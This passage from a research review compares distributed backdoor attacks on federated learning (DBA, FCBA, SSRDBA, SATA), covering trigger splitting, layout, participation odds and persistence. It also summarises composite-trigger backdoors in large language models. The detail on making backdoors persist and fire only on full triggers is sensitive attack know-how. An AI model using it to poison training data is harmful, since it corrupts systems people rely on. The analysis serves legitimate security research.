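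Zhuang and colleagues also used two passes, which may be partly why DBA did so badly in their CIFAR-10 runs. That can't be the only reason, because their split trigger worked as well as the full one on Fashion-MNIST, also with a small network and two passes. They poisoned half of each attacker's data, compared with less than a third in the 2026 runs, which may have made up for the short training.

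### One injection against four

The 2020 paper's strongest evidence that splitting makes a backdoor last longer comes from the scaled schedule, in which the split attack injected four times and the single attacker injected once.

Lian and colleagues ran a similar schedule on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. They scaled each update so that it entered the shared model at full strength. They tested the two attacks from the 2020 paper, which are the split attack and a single attacker who injects once, in round 7. They also tested four attackers who each inject the full trigger once, and one attacker who injects it four times.

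Right after the last injection, all of these attacks had success rates between 90% and 98%. They diverged as honest clients trained. After 100 rounds, the split attack had kept 8.5 points more than the attacker who injected once, which reproduces DBA's advantage. But the four attackers with the full trigger had kept 22.8 points more than that same attacker, and they beat the split attack in every seed, by 12.8 points on average. The one attacker who injected four times finished 6.1 points behind the four attackers with the full trigger and about 7 points ahead of the split attack.

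On CIFAR-10, repeated injection makes the attack stronger under the scaled schedule, but splitting the trigger reduces that gain. The rerun did not test MNIST on this schedule, so the original 68-point gap there remains unresolved. The rerun also used a lower learning rate than the 2020 experiments, and one of its five single-injection runs failed and produced no usable result.

Xie and colleagues recognized the problem of unequal injections and tested it in an appendix. They let the single attacker inject as often as the split attackers did, but cut its poisoning in two ways so that the total stayed the same.

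In the first test, the single attacker poisoned fewer samples per batch than each split attacker: 5 against 20 on MNIST, 1 against 4 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 3 against 9 on the loan data, which had three split attackers. The split trigger did better on MNIST and the loan data, and the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the second test, the share of poisoned images stayed the same, but the single attacker used only a quarter of its data for each injection. The split trigger then lasted longer on all three image datasets.

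The first test is what the 2026 paper calls pixel-matched. Five images with 16 trigger pixels each contain as many trigger pixels in total as 20 images with 4 each, and both sides inject equally often. This is a much better comparison than the one in the body of the 2020 paper, and splitting did worse on two of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the single attacker won with one poisoned image in each batch. DBA still did better on MNIST, which may reflect a real benefit of splitting there or the fact that the split attackers poisoned four times as many images.

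Xie and colleagues call this "not a totally fair comparison" because the single malicious client may attack several times, while each of DBA's clients attacks only once. The objection is somewhat reasonable for a network of phones, where four fake phones that each inject once are more plausible than one phone that injects four times. It is weaker for a consortium of organisations, where a single member can easily inject four times.

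But the objection applies only to the use of one client. The attack that beat DBA on every seed in the CIFAR-10 rerun used four clients, each injecting the full trigger once, as they would in a phone network.

Better training might also make the other three attackers unnecessary. Neurotoxin (2022) has the attacker avoid the parameters that honest clients change most, so that honest training overwrites less of the backdoor. Lian and colleagues gave their single attacker a version of it. On average, it did no better than the plain single attacker on any combination of dataset and network, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 it was 8.3 points worse at the end of the attack. These results are weak evidence about Neurotoxin itself, because their version estimated the direction of honest training from the last change to the shared model instead of computing it from clean data, and they warn that the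 tuned original may do better. It is still unknown whether a strong single attacker can match four ordinary ones.

### Where the pieces sit

All the runs described so far use the compact layout, with the bars a few pixels apart. This layout became the usual choice partly because of a test in the 2020 paper. On the scaled schedule, Xie and colleagues gradually widened the gaps between the four bars until there was one in each corner of the image. With the bars in the corners, attack success was low on all three image datasets, both right after the last injection and many rounds later.

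"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" suggests that widely separated trigger pieces may work poorly because a convolutional network builds up its view of an image from small neighbouring patches and cannot recognise the pattern across such large gaps. On MNIST, success also dropped at medium gaps, where one of the trigger's bars crosses the middle of the image. With no gap at all, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster. The paper recommends leaving some gap, and later studies mostly kept the compact layout.

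Lian and colleagues moved the same bars apart under random participation, with four attackers on each side of the comparison, and got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the full trigger in the compact layout but 3.8 points ahead with the bars 8 pixels apart. With the bars in the corners, it was 16.6 points ahead of the full trigger, leading in every seed, and 29.0 points ahead of the pixel-matched attack.

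Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's success rate by 28.5 points, to about 72%, but the full trigger's by only 2.3 points, to about 56%. The split trigger's lead was 7.1 points when the attack ended and grew while honest clients trained.

The next table shows the split trigger's lead over the full trigger after 100 honest rounds, in percentage points, with four attackers in each case. A minus sign means the full trigger did better. VGG-11 is an older image network, and the traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German benchmark.

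| Data and network | Compact layout | Corner layout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | −38.3 | −35.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | −54.0 | −48.4 |

The greyscale version rules out colour as the explanation. The Fashion-MNIST results with ResNet-18 were uninformative because both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time in either layout.

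The two small networks are the exception. On both, the split trigger in the corner layout finished the attack about 63 points behind the full trigger. These attackers made only two passes over their data, and in the compact layout a similar loss disappeared with six. Lian and colleagues did not rerun the corner layout with longer training, so the losses may come from too few passes or from something about small networks and distant pieces.

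On MNIST, then, the two papers agree that corner pieces did badly. They disagree about CIFAR-10, and their experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

- **Schedule.** In 2020 each attacker injected one scaled update. In 2026 the server sampled the attackers at random over 200 rounds and averaged in many small updates.
- **Learning rate.** In 2020 honest clients trained at a rate of 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 attackers at 0.05. In 2026 everyone used 0.01.
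- **Comparison.** Xie and colleagues measured only the split attack in the corner layout, so nobody knows whether a full trigger spread over the corners would have failed on their schedule too.

Lian and colleagues tested scaled injections only with the compact layout, and the corner layout only with random participation. They did not test scaled injections with corner pieces, the combination that failed in 2020. The obvious next test would be to run that combination alongside a whole-trigger attack by the same clients.

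The explanation from 2020 does not fit the newer results well. If a network had to detect the four bars together as one pattern, more distance between them should have weakened the split trigger on CIFAR-10 in 2026, but it made the trigger stronger. In those runs, models trained on the pieces also responded strongly to a single bar, so they did not need to connect distant parts of the image.

The 2020 failure is still hard to explain. If one bar were enough to set off the backdoor, the fourth injection alone should have made the attack work, however far away the other three bars were. Perhaps the scaled schedule produces a backdoor that depends more on the pieces appearing together. The 2020 paper reports lower success for single bars than for the full trigger, but that is far from enough to establish this.

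It is also unclear why moving the bars to the corners helps. The move puts them farther apart, but it also puts each one at the edge of the picture, where backdoors lasted longer in the 2020 location test. Position alone may not explain much, because the compact trigger already sits in one corner. The run with bars 8 pixels apart is consistent with distance mattering, but it also changed the bars' positions. Lian and colleagues list the question as open.

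### How far the 2026 results reach

With only five seeds, if two attacks were equally good, the chance that the same one would win in every seed is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, just above the 5% threshold that many researchers use. Lian and colleagues therefore report ranges and count how many seeds agree, and do not claim statistical significance. The small number of seeds matters little for the effect of adding attackers, which is large and appeared in every seed of every setting, but it matters more for the smaller effects of splitting the trigger.

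The corner runs also call for some caution because the researchers added them after seeing the main results. They fixed the main experiment's settings before running the five seeds, but added the corner layout, longer training and scaled schedule later, and they label all three exploratory. Although they wrote down a plan before each set of extra runs, a layout that reverses a result is easier to find when you look for one. The gain also appeared on two networks and two other versions of the image data, which makes a fluke less likely.

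All of the evidence concerns small patches on images, with plain averaging and at most 14 attackers. Even when the two attacks are matched on updates, each poisoned image from a split attacker carries a quarter of the trigger, in a different shape and place. No experimental design can remove this difference, so comparing the two attacks always involves more than whether the trigger was split.

Xie and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026, a few weeks after the re-examination came out. Lian and colleagues have posted their code, settings and results for every seed, so other researchers could check the disputed runs.

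## What does a model learn when each client shows it only one piece?

The full trigger activates the backdoor in the shared model even though no client trained on it. The model may have combined the bars into a single pattern that works only as a whole, or it may have learned several smaller triggers whose effects add up. In the second case, an attacker could activate the backdoor with part of the pattern, and a test that uses only the full trigger would not reveal this.

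### An illustration with four weights

This example is invented and much simpler than any real network. Suppose the model has one weight for each of the four trigger pieces, all starting at 0, and adds up the weights of the pieces it finds in an image. If the total reaches 8, the model predicts the target label. The four attackers are the only clients. In each round, each attacker makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the total for its own poisoned images up to 8, and the server averages the four updates.

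In the first case, four attackers each train on images containing all four pieces of the trigger, so the smallest change that adds 8 in total puts 2 on each piece. All four send the same update, so the average is also 2 on each piece. The full trigger then scores exactly 8, and the attackers stop because they have nothing left to correct, which leaves the score for a single piece at 2.

A split-trigger attacker's images contain only its own piece, so it has to put the whole 8 on that piece's weight. The other three attackers don't change that weight, so averaging reduces the 8 to 2. After one round, both attacks produce the same model, with 2 on each piece, and the full trigger works. In a model that adds up evidence, the full trigger can work even if no client trained on it.

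The difference appears in the next round, when each split-trigger attacker finds that its own piece scores 2 but needs 8. It adds the missing 6, which averaging reduces to 1.5, so the piece now scores 3.5. In the following round the attacker adds the missing 4.5, which raises the score to about 4.6. After t rounds each piece scores 8 × (1 − (3/4)^t).

| Score after | One piece | Two pieces | Three pieces | Full trigger |
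|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trigger training, any round | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Split training, round 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Split training, round 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
| Split training, round 3 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| Split training, round 10 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 22.6 | 30.2 |

Any three pieces are enough from round 2, and any two from round 3. The score of a single piece approaches 8. Real images differ in how much evidence it takes to flip their classification, so a piece scoring 7.5 would already work on many of them.

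The example leaves out the honest clients. If six of them join each round and leave the four weights unchanged, each piece's weight moves only a tenth of the way towards 8 per round instead of a quarter. In practice, honest clients would also disturb the weights while training on their own data. Real networks are not linear, so a layer can respond to a combination of bars in a way that no sum of separate weights describes. Real attackers also minimise a loss that keeps shrinking after the label has flipped, so whole-trigger attackers would not stop at 8.

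The example also seems to overstate the advantage of splitting the trigger. Its full-trigger score approaches 32 instead of 8, so a split backdoor should be far harder to erase. On fully connected networks, which resemble the example most, Lian and colleagues found that the four split-trigger attackers beat the four whole-trigger ones by 0.2 to 12.5 points. On convolutional networks, the split-trigger attackers had no consistent lead in the compact layout. The example is therefore a better guide to what single pieces do than to how strong the attack is.

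### What the 2020 experiments showed

When Xie and colleagues tested the shared model on the repeated schedule, the full trigger had a higher success rate than any piece and became effective sooner. On the scaled schedule, the full trigger stayed effective longer than any piece after honest training resumed. Some pieces had low success rates even where the full trigger did well, so they conclude that the full trigger can succeed without equally successful pieces. The table above shows the same result after one or two rounds.

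They then examined the models with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most raise the score of a given class. They stamped a handwritten 4 with each of the four bars in turn. The model still classified it as a 4 every time, and the heat map for the target label showed nothing in the corner where the bar was. With all four bars, the model classified it as a 2 and the heat map lit up in that corner. The same happened with an 8 and a 5.

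These pictures are the most direct evidence that the pieces work only in combination, but they cover three digits that the researchers picked as examples. A piece that worked on 40% of test images would still fail on most of them, so a few examples are not enough to estimate its success rate.

Xie and colleagues also trained soft decision trees to imitate their networks' predictions. At each branching point, a soft decision tree multiplies every input value by a learned weight, and the total determines how strongly it favours each branch. Because the trees imitate the networks, these weights give a rough idea of what the networks rely on. The trees reached about 90% accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

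The pixels under the trigger had extreme weights in the tree for the poisoned MNIST model but not in the clean tree. For the loan data, the researchers ranked all 91 features by their weight at the top of the tree and turned the ranks into scores, with the most important features near 100. The six trigger features scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model and between 28 and 82 in the poisoned one. When the researchers multiplied each weight by the feature's value, the trigger features' scores barely changed on clean records but were above 90 on triggered ones. This fits a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

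But the trees cannot show whether the pieces depend on one another. In the illustration, every piece gains weight whether it ends at 2 or 7.5, so a tree would mark the trigger area as important in both cases.

### Testing every combination

Settling the question requires testing the incomplete combinations. Four pieces make 15 non-empty sets: four single pieces, six pairs, four triples and the full trigger. Of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, only two report success rates for single pieces, and none tests all the sets.

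They define two possible outcomes, using a high threshold τ and a low threshold ε:

- **Necessary composition.** The full trigger succeeds on at least a share τ of images, and no incomplete set succeeds on more than a share ε.
- **Independently effective pieces.** At least one piece succeeds on a share τ or more by itself.

A model shows partial composition if its full trigger reaches τ but it fits neither description. With τ at 80% and ε at 20%, a backdoor that "needs all its pieces" must work at least 80% of the time with all four bars and at most 20% of the time with any three.

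Lian and colleagues applied these tests to the four-attacker models from their main experiment. Whole-trigger and split training each produced 60 models, one for each combination of six data and network pairings, five seeds, and random or forced participation. The researchers measured all 15 sets at the end of the attack, with no defence on the server.

| Data and network (10 split models each) | Split models where the full trigger reached 80% | Split models where one piece reached 80% | Best piece relative to full trigger, split training | Best piece relative to full trigger, whole-trigger training |
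|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10 | 8 | 86% | 4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3 | 3 | 94% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 10 | 1 | 69% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 2 | 73% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9 | 5 | 88% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6 | 0 | 89% | 30% |
| All | 43 | 19 | 86% | 19% |

The last two columns are medians over models whose full trigger worked at least half the time. After split training, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% after whole-trigger training. Adding the other three pieces to the best one raised the success rate by a median of 13.2 points in split-trained models and 76.0 points in whole-trigger models.

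In 19 of the 60 split models, one piece alone reached 80%. In another 17, even the full trigger fell short of 80%, mostly on the small networks where attackers made too few passes over their data. The 19 are therefore 44% of the 43 models where the full trigger reached 80%. No single piece reached 80% in any whole-trigger model.

The counts depend on the threshold, so the ratios in the last two columns are a better guide. VGG-11 has no model in the third column, although its best pieces did 89% as well as the full trigger. Under forced participation, the full trigger succeeded on about 87% of images on that network, so a piece that does 89% as well succeeds on about 78% and just misses the threshold.

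No model needed every piece, including the models trained on the full trigger, so this result distinguishes the two kinds of training less well. In all 57 whole-trigger models that reached 80%, some incomplete set worked on more than 20% of images. In about half of them, the best single piece was below that level, so the set must have had two or three pieces. The illustration explains this if images vary, because three pieces score 6, which is too little for a typical image but enough for one that already looks somewhat like the target class.

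The fully connected networks also help rule out the explanation that training on one bar teaches the network to recognise the others. This might happen in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, because the four bars have the same shape. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it can't share learning this way. In these networks, single pieces were still strong triggers after split training and very weak ones after whole-trigger training.

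Lian and colleagues found the same contrast in supplementary runs that varied the data, the layout and the length of training. After split training, the best piece reached a median of 64% to 99% of the full trigger's success rate. After whole-trigger training it reached 14% to 46%, except in settings where the full trigger succeeded more than 94% of the time. When each attacker had two neighbouring pieces, the best single piece fell in between, at 62%.

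The other study with results for single pieces, *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), attacked graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points such as molecules. The pieces were small random graphs. With two attackers among five clients, one piece usually did about as well as the full trigger on two of their three datasets. Single pieces worked even when one attacker had trained only on the full trigger. They checked that attacker's own model before averaging on one dataset, and it already responded to each piece.

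Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from DBA to the distance between trigger pieces. DBA's bars lie within three pixels of one another, so a model can learn them as one pattern, whereas the pieces of a graph trigger land in random places. Distance may be part of the explanation, but in the supplementary image runs with bars in the four corners, whole-trigger models mostly still responded weakly to single pieces. The similarity of the graph pieces may also matter. They all came from the same random process with the same size and density, so a model that had learned to spot one dense cluster might respond to any of them.

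### Reconciling the two accounts

In both the 2020 and 2026 results, the full trigger does better than a single piece after split training, but the size of the gap differs. The heat maps suggest a reason. Xie and colleagues took them all from one MNIST model at round 16 of the repeated schedule, after an attack that began at round 10, so each attacker had contributed only six or seven updates. In the 2026 experiment, each attacker contributed about 20 before the measurement.

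In the illustration with six honest clients added, the full trigger passes 8 in the third round. After six rounds, each piece scores about 3.8 and the full trigger 15, so an observer would find the full trigger working perfectly and none of the four pieces working alone. After 20 rounds, each piece scores about 7. The same attack can therefore look like a single composite trigger early on and several separate triggers later.

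This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and some evidence is against it. The 2020 attackers made ten passes over their MNIST data per round at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with two passes at 0.01 in 2026, so each of their updates probably taught the model much more. Xie and colleagues mention that success on single pieces kept rising under continued poisoning on the loan data but not on MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, though they do not say clearly whether this was for the split attack or the single attacker. If it was for the split attack, more time alone would not have made the MNIST pieces effective.

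Part of the disagreement also arises because the 2026 ratios use only the most effective of the four pieces in each model, while the heat maps show all four. The other three pieces may be much weaker. Measuring all 15 combinations of pieces after every round of DBA's original schedule would show whether the pieces become effective over time.

### A backdoor that needs every piece has to be trained that way

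In the 2026 image experiments, single fragments of the trigger could usually activate the backdoor, although descriptions of the attack often imply that all the fragments must be present. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), for example, explains that the attacker combines the local triggers "rather than using them individually to activate the backdoor". This accurately describes what the attacker does at test time, but it doesn't mean that a fragment is harmless alone. It therefore matters whether a repair that removes the full trigger leaves a working fragment behind.

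The model learns that one piece is enough because each poisoned image contains only one, and nothing in the training data makes its response depend on the others.

Work outside federated learning shows how to build a backdoor that activates only when the whole trigger is present. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model to misbehave only when two trigger words appeared, one in the user's instruction and one in the text it was working on. Requiring both makes an ordinary user less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. They found that a model may treat one word as sufficient, so they added training examples that paired an incomplete trigger with the correct answer.

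The number of counterexamples strongly affected how often a partial trigger set off the backdoor. In one test on a model with six billion parameters, the instruction word alone set it off 3.4% of the time when the attackers added as many counterexamples of each type as fully triggered examples, and 35.1% of the time when they added half as many. Counterexamples with one word missing were not enough, because the backdoor also fired when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement the model had never seen in training. Huang and colleagues had to add counterexamples for misplaced words as well.

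*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the same method for a backdoor that requires both a particular opening token and an input above a certain length. Its training set covers all four combinations of these conditions, and only the examples that meet both have the malicious output.

A trigger split into four pieces has 14 incomplete combinations to cover. *Beyond Traditional Threats* uses the same 14, but its attackers pair them with the target label, which trains the model to respond to incomplete triggers.

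Training on parts of a trigger and attacking with more of it is also an established technique in centralised poisoning. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) cuts a trigger image into 16 pieces, blends a random half of them into each poisoned training image and uses the full trigger at test time. The partial triggers are meant to make poisoned training images harder to tell apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations, and the stronger trigger at test time makes up for the weaker ones in training.

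To make a backdoor that needs every piece of the trigger, attackers would have to give their single-piece images the correct labels, which would teach the model not to respond to one piece alone. They would also need new images that contain several pieces and carry the target label, so at least some clients would have to hold more of the trigger than DBA gives them.

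## How do the attackers cope when some of them are not selected?

When each attacker holds a different piece of the trigger, the attack needs all of them to participate. If the server never selects the client with the top left bar, no update trains the model to respond to that bar. Lian and colleagues call this a coverage failure. It can also happen when a selected client drops out, responds too late or refuses to attack. Attackers who all train on the full trigger are interchangeable, so losing one only weakens the attack.

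### The odds

Take the usual simulation, with four controlled clients among 100 and ten selected at random in each round. The chance that the server picks all four in the same round is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 1 / 18,700

The server picks none of the four attackers in 65% of rounds, exactly one in 30%, and two or more in only 5%. The pieces of the trigger therefore usually reach the model one at a time, with some rounds of only honest clients in between.

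All four attackers are much more likely to be selected at some point than in the same round. A given client misses one round with probability 0.9 and 20 in a row with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. All four have been selected within 20 rounds with probability 0.59, so in about two attacks out of five at least one piece of the trigger is still missing by then.

The attackers can improve these odds by overlapping their pieces. Suppose the first attacker holds pieces 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, the third 3 and 4, and the fourth 4 and 1. Any three of them cover the whole trigger, and so do the first and third or the second and fourth. The chance that the model has been trained on every piece within 20 rounds rises to 0.95.

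| What each of the four attackers holds | Every piece has arrived within 10 rounds | Within 20 rounds | Within 40 rounds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 20 rounds |
| Two neighbouring pieces | 0.67 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 9 rounds |
| Full trigger | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 3 rounds |

The risk that a controlled client is never selected is therefore a serious problem in a short attack but almost no problem in a long one. In the 200-round attacks that Lian and colleagues ran, the server selected each controlled client about 20 times, and the chance that any of them was never selected was less than one in a hundred million.

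But a piece that has arrived can also fade, because honest training weakens it until a client holding it is selected again. If only one client holds the piece, that happens every ten rounds on average. With two holders, the gap falls to about five rounds. Four attackers who each hold the full trigger refresh all of it about every three rounds.

The table is also based on the doubtful assumption that the attack needs all four pieces. After split training, the best single piece usually worked almost as well as the full trigger, so a model never trained on one of the pieces might still contain a dangerous backdoor. Lian and colleagues point out that studies rarely isolate the effect of missing pieces under random sampling.

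### Random against forced participation

Dao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the split trigger works less well when clients are selected at random. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an attacker controlled ten of 100 clients for 300 rounds, and each of these clients poisoned its data whenever the server selected it. Another 300 rounds of honest training followed. The split trigger had as many pixels in total as the fixed trigger they compared it with.

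Over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the fixed trigger worked on 58.2% of test images and the split trigger on 37.8%. The fixed trigger peaked at 70.5% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attackers left, while the split trigger peaked at 46.1%. The split trigger was also weaker when the attackers scaled their updates and injected the backdoor only once.

Dao and colleagues blame the loss of synchrony. The attackers poison together in DBA's own experiments, but under random selection their updates arrive at different times and, on this account, no longer add up to a consistent pattern. Dao and colleagues say the split attack became stronger and lasted longer when they made the attackers participate as they had in the original experiments, but they give no figures.

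Their results on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, do not fit this explanation. The fixed trigger reached 65.2%, while the split trigger reached 0.2%, which is effectively no backdoor. The attacker controlled about 355 of 3,550 clients, and the server selected 30 per round, so an average round included about three attackers. If the trigger had four pieces, each piece would have reached the model in more than half of all rounds, so the absence of some attackers can hardly have caused such a complete failure.

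The size of the pieces is a more likely cause. The full trigger on FEMNIST was 4 by 4 pixels, so each of the four pieces had four pixels, and the network was small. Lian and colleagues saw the split trigger fail in similar conditions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it worked when the attackers trained for longer.

Lian and colleagues ran their main comparison under both kinds of participation, with about 80 malicious updates in each case. The table shows the split trigger's lead, in percentage points, over the full trigger when the same four attackers use it. The trigger's bars are in DBA's compact layout.

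| Data and network | End of attack, random | End of attack, forced | After 100 honest rounds, random | After 100 honest rounds, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | +0.7 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | −56.1 | −53.6 | −38.3 | −6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | +1.6 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +12.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | −53.8 | −20.5 | −54.0 | −21.2 |
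| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −9.6 | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | −0.4 | −16.5 | −7.7 |

After the honest rounds, forced participation favoured the split trigger in all six rows, which gives Dao and colleagues some support. However, part of the gain arises because every backdoor faded more after the short forced attack, leaving less room for a difference between the triggers. On ResNet-18, the split trigger kept about four fifths of the full trigger's success rate under both kinds of participation.

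On CIFAR-10, selecting the attackers together helped the split trigger slightly but did not make it better than the full one. The advantage Dao and colleagues saw from enforced participation may come mostly from extra malicious updates, since placing every attacker in every round increases the number of these updates unless the experimenter shortens the attack to compensate.

### Giving each attacker more of the trigger

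SSRDBA, a 2025 attack described by Lian and colleagues, gives the attackers overlapping pieces of the trigger. It borrows from secret sharing, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret so that any sufficiently large group of holders can reconstruct it. The n attackers are arranged in a ring, and each takes m neighbouring pieces. A piece is missing only if all m of its holders are missing, so any n − m + 1 attackers hold the whole trigger between them. The example above has n = 4 and m = 2.

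SSRDBA was designed to cope more with "rebels", clients who promise to attack and then do not, than with the server's sampling. An attacker the server skips in one round will probably contribute its piece of the trigger in a later one, but a rebel never does. Under a disjoint split, one rebel leaves a permanent gap, while a ring with m = 2 tolerates any one rebel and a ring with m = 3 tolerates any two.

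In two of SSRDBA's three test settings, the server selected every client in every round (30 of 30 on Fashion-MNIST and 40 of 40 on CIFAR-10). Those tests can show how well overlap copes with refusal, but not how well it copes with random selection. The comparison with DBA matched the size of the trigger rather than the number of attackers, which gave DBA more attackers (12 against 7 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 against 9 on CIFAR-10), so a larger group does not explain SSRDBA's results. It is less clear how much data each attacker poisoned, because the SSRDBA paper gives the share as 50% in one place and 10% in another.

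Lian and colleagues compared four attackers using the ring with four attackers using one piece each. Under random participation on CIFAR-10, the overlapping attackers kept 56.6% success on ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds, compared with 43.6% for the disjoint ones. On VGG-11 the figures were 58.8% and 44.3%. Across both networks and both kinds of participation, overlap raised success by 10 to 14 points. This made the split attack about as successful as four attackers using the full trigger, who kept 53.2% on ResNet-18 and 60.8% on VGG-11 under random participation, although the overlapping attackers put only half as many trigger pixels on each poisoned image.

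A fairer comparison for the overlapping attackers may be four clients who use the full trigger on half as many images, so that both groups use the same number of trigger pixels. On ResNet-18, the overlapping attackers beat these clients in every seed, by 6.8 points on average after the honest rounds.

At most a few points of the gain from overlap can come from covering for absent attackers. Under forced participation, where no attacker is ever absent, overlap still added 10.1 points on ResNet-18 and 11.5 on VGG-11. Under random participation, it added 13.0 and 14.4.

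The rest probably comes from what each poisoned image contains. Two bars give the network a larger pattern to learn than one and teach it to associate the bars with each other. Results from the small networks support this. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers with one bar each reached 40.6% at the end of the attack, while those with two bars reached 94.3%, nearly the same as the full trigger's 94.4%. Two passes over the data were enough for the network to learn an eight-pixel share, but not a single bar.

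SATA, another attack from 2025, leaves the trigger fragments with separate clients but lets each client randomly associate other fragments with its own during training, with a probability of 0.5 in the published settings. The attackers phase in the poison over the first 20 rounds. The association means that a selected client can teach the model something about the fragments of clients that the server did not select. However, it requires every attacker to know the other fragments, so the attackers cannot keep them secret from one another.

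SATA's reported success rate on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds is 86.7%, which isn't directly comparable with the rate about half as high that the disjoint split kept in the 2026 experiments. SATA had five attackers among 50 clients, with ten selected per round, so each round included one malicious update on average, compared with 0.4 in the 2026 setting. Over 200 rounds, that is about 200 malicious updates instead of 80. The 86.7% is also the best of three runs, and split-trigger results vary a lot from run to run.

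Attackers can also train one client on the full trigger and the others on fragments, as in an earlier "shadow" attack that *CASBA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. The full pattern then reaches the model whenever the server selects that primary attacker, which happens about once in ten rounds in the usual simulation.

Wu and colleagues studied a different cause of absence, weak devices. A poisoning client often trains for longer than an honest one, and on a slow phone it may run out of memory or miss the server's deadline. Their version measures each controlled device's capacity and adjusts its part in the attack to match. It used 5.8% less memory per training step on average, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 3%.

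### Every combination, and the clients it takes

FCBA, the full combination backdoor attack introduced in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, takes overlap to its limit. It hands out every possible combination of pieces, one to each attacker. With m pieces there are 2^m combinations, since each piece is either in or out. The empty one is a clean image and the complete one is the full trigger, which the attackers save for test time. That leaves

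2^m − 2

attackers. Four pieces make 14, of whom four hold a single piece, six hold a pair and four hold three pieces. Each piece appears in seven of the 14 combinations, so under random selection it would reach the model in about 53% of rounds, compared with 10% when only one client holds it.

FCBA's designers tested their attack on the scaled schedule and measured success after 120 honest rounds:

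| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (16 classes of GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCBA, 14 attackers | 99.5% | 79.5% | 57.8% |
| DBA, 4 attackers | 64.6% | 70.7% | 0.95% |

The comparison gave FCBA and DBA the same total number of trigger pixels. On CIFAR-10, each FCBA attacker's batch contained two poisoned images with an average of two trigger pieces each, and each DBA attacker's batch contained 14 poisoned images with one piece each. Across all attackers, that is 56 pieces for each attack. But FCBA had 14 injections, while DBA had four.

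To address this, the FCBA experiments included two further versions of DBA, both with 14 injections and the same total number of poisoned pixels. One spread the injections over the original four clients and the other over 14. With four clients, increasing the injections from four to 14 made the backdoor last longer on all three datasets, which suggests that the combinations don't explain all of FCBA's advantage over DBA. FCBA still did better than this version. The version with 14 clients gave no consistent result.

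Lian and colleagues gave the full trigger to the same 14 clients, which none of these versions did. They used random participation and unscaled updates, so their test covers how FCBA divides the trigger but not its schedule. On CIFAR-10, 14 attackers with the full trigger gained 48.7 points over one such attacker at the end of the attack and 58.2 after 100 honest rounds. On Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network, they gained 74.5 and 83.4. Replacing the full trigger with FCBA's combinations added another 1.0 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-10, and 0.2 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST.

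Those gains are small, but they were positive in every seed. On CIFAR-10 they contrast with the result for the disjoint split, which did worse than the full trigger in the same layout. Combinations therefore seem to repair a weakness of DBA. An attacker with 14 clients would gain something from them, but an attacker with four would gain far more by adding ten clients than by rearranging the trigger.

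FCBA also has a problem with selection. The FCBA paper criticises DBA for placing malicious clients in every round, which a real server would not do, and chooses single injections as the more practical attack. On CIFAR-10, however, its attack ran from round 314 to round 340, which fits 14 injections two rounds apart. Random sampling would not produce such a regular schedule. If each attacker injected the first time the server selected it, the last would inject after about 31 rounds on average, which is not a long delay.

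The greater danger is that two or more attackers are selected in the same round. With 14 controlled clients among 100, this happens in 42% of rounds, and simultaneous full-strength injections ruined the attack when Xie and colleagues tried them. FCBA's attackers would need a way to know who else is in the round, or would have to use a smaller scaling factor throughout.

The number of attackers needed also grows quickly, from 30 for five pieces to 62 for six and 510 for nine. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the number of attackers independent of the number of pieces. It gives each client one of FCBA's combinations but does not require a client for every combination. It picks a subset with Latin hypercube sampling, a statistical method for spreading a few samples evenly over many possibilities, so that the pieces stay balanced however many clients the attacker has.

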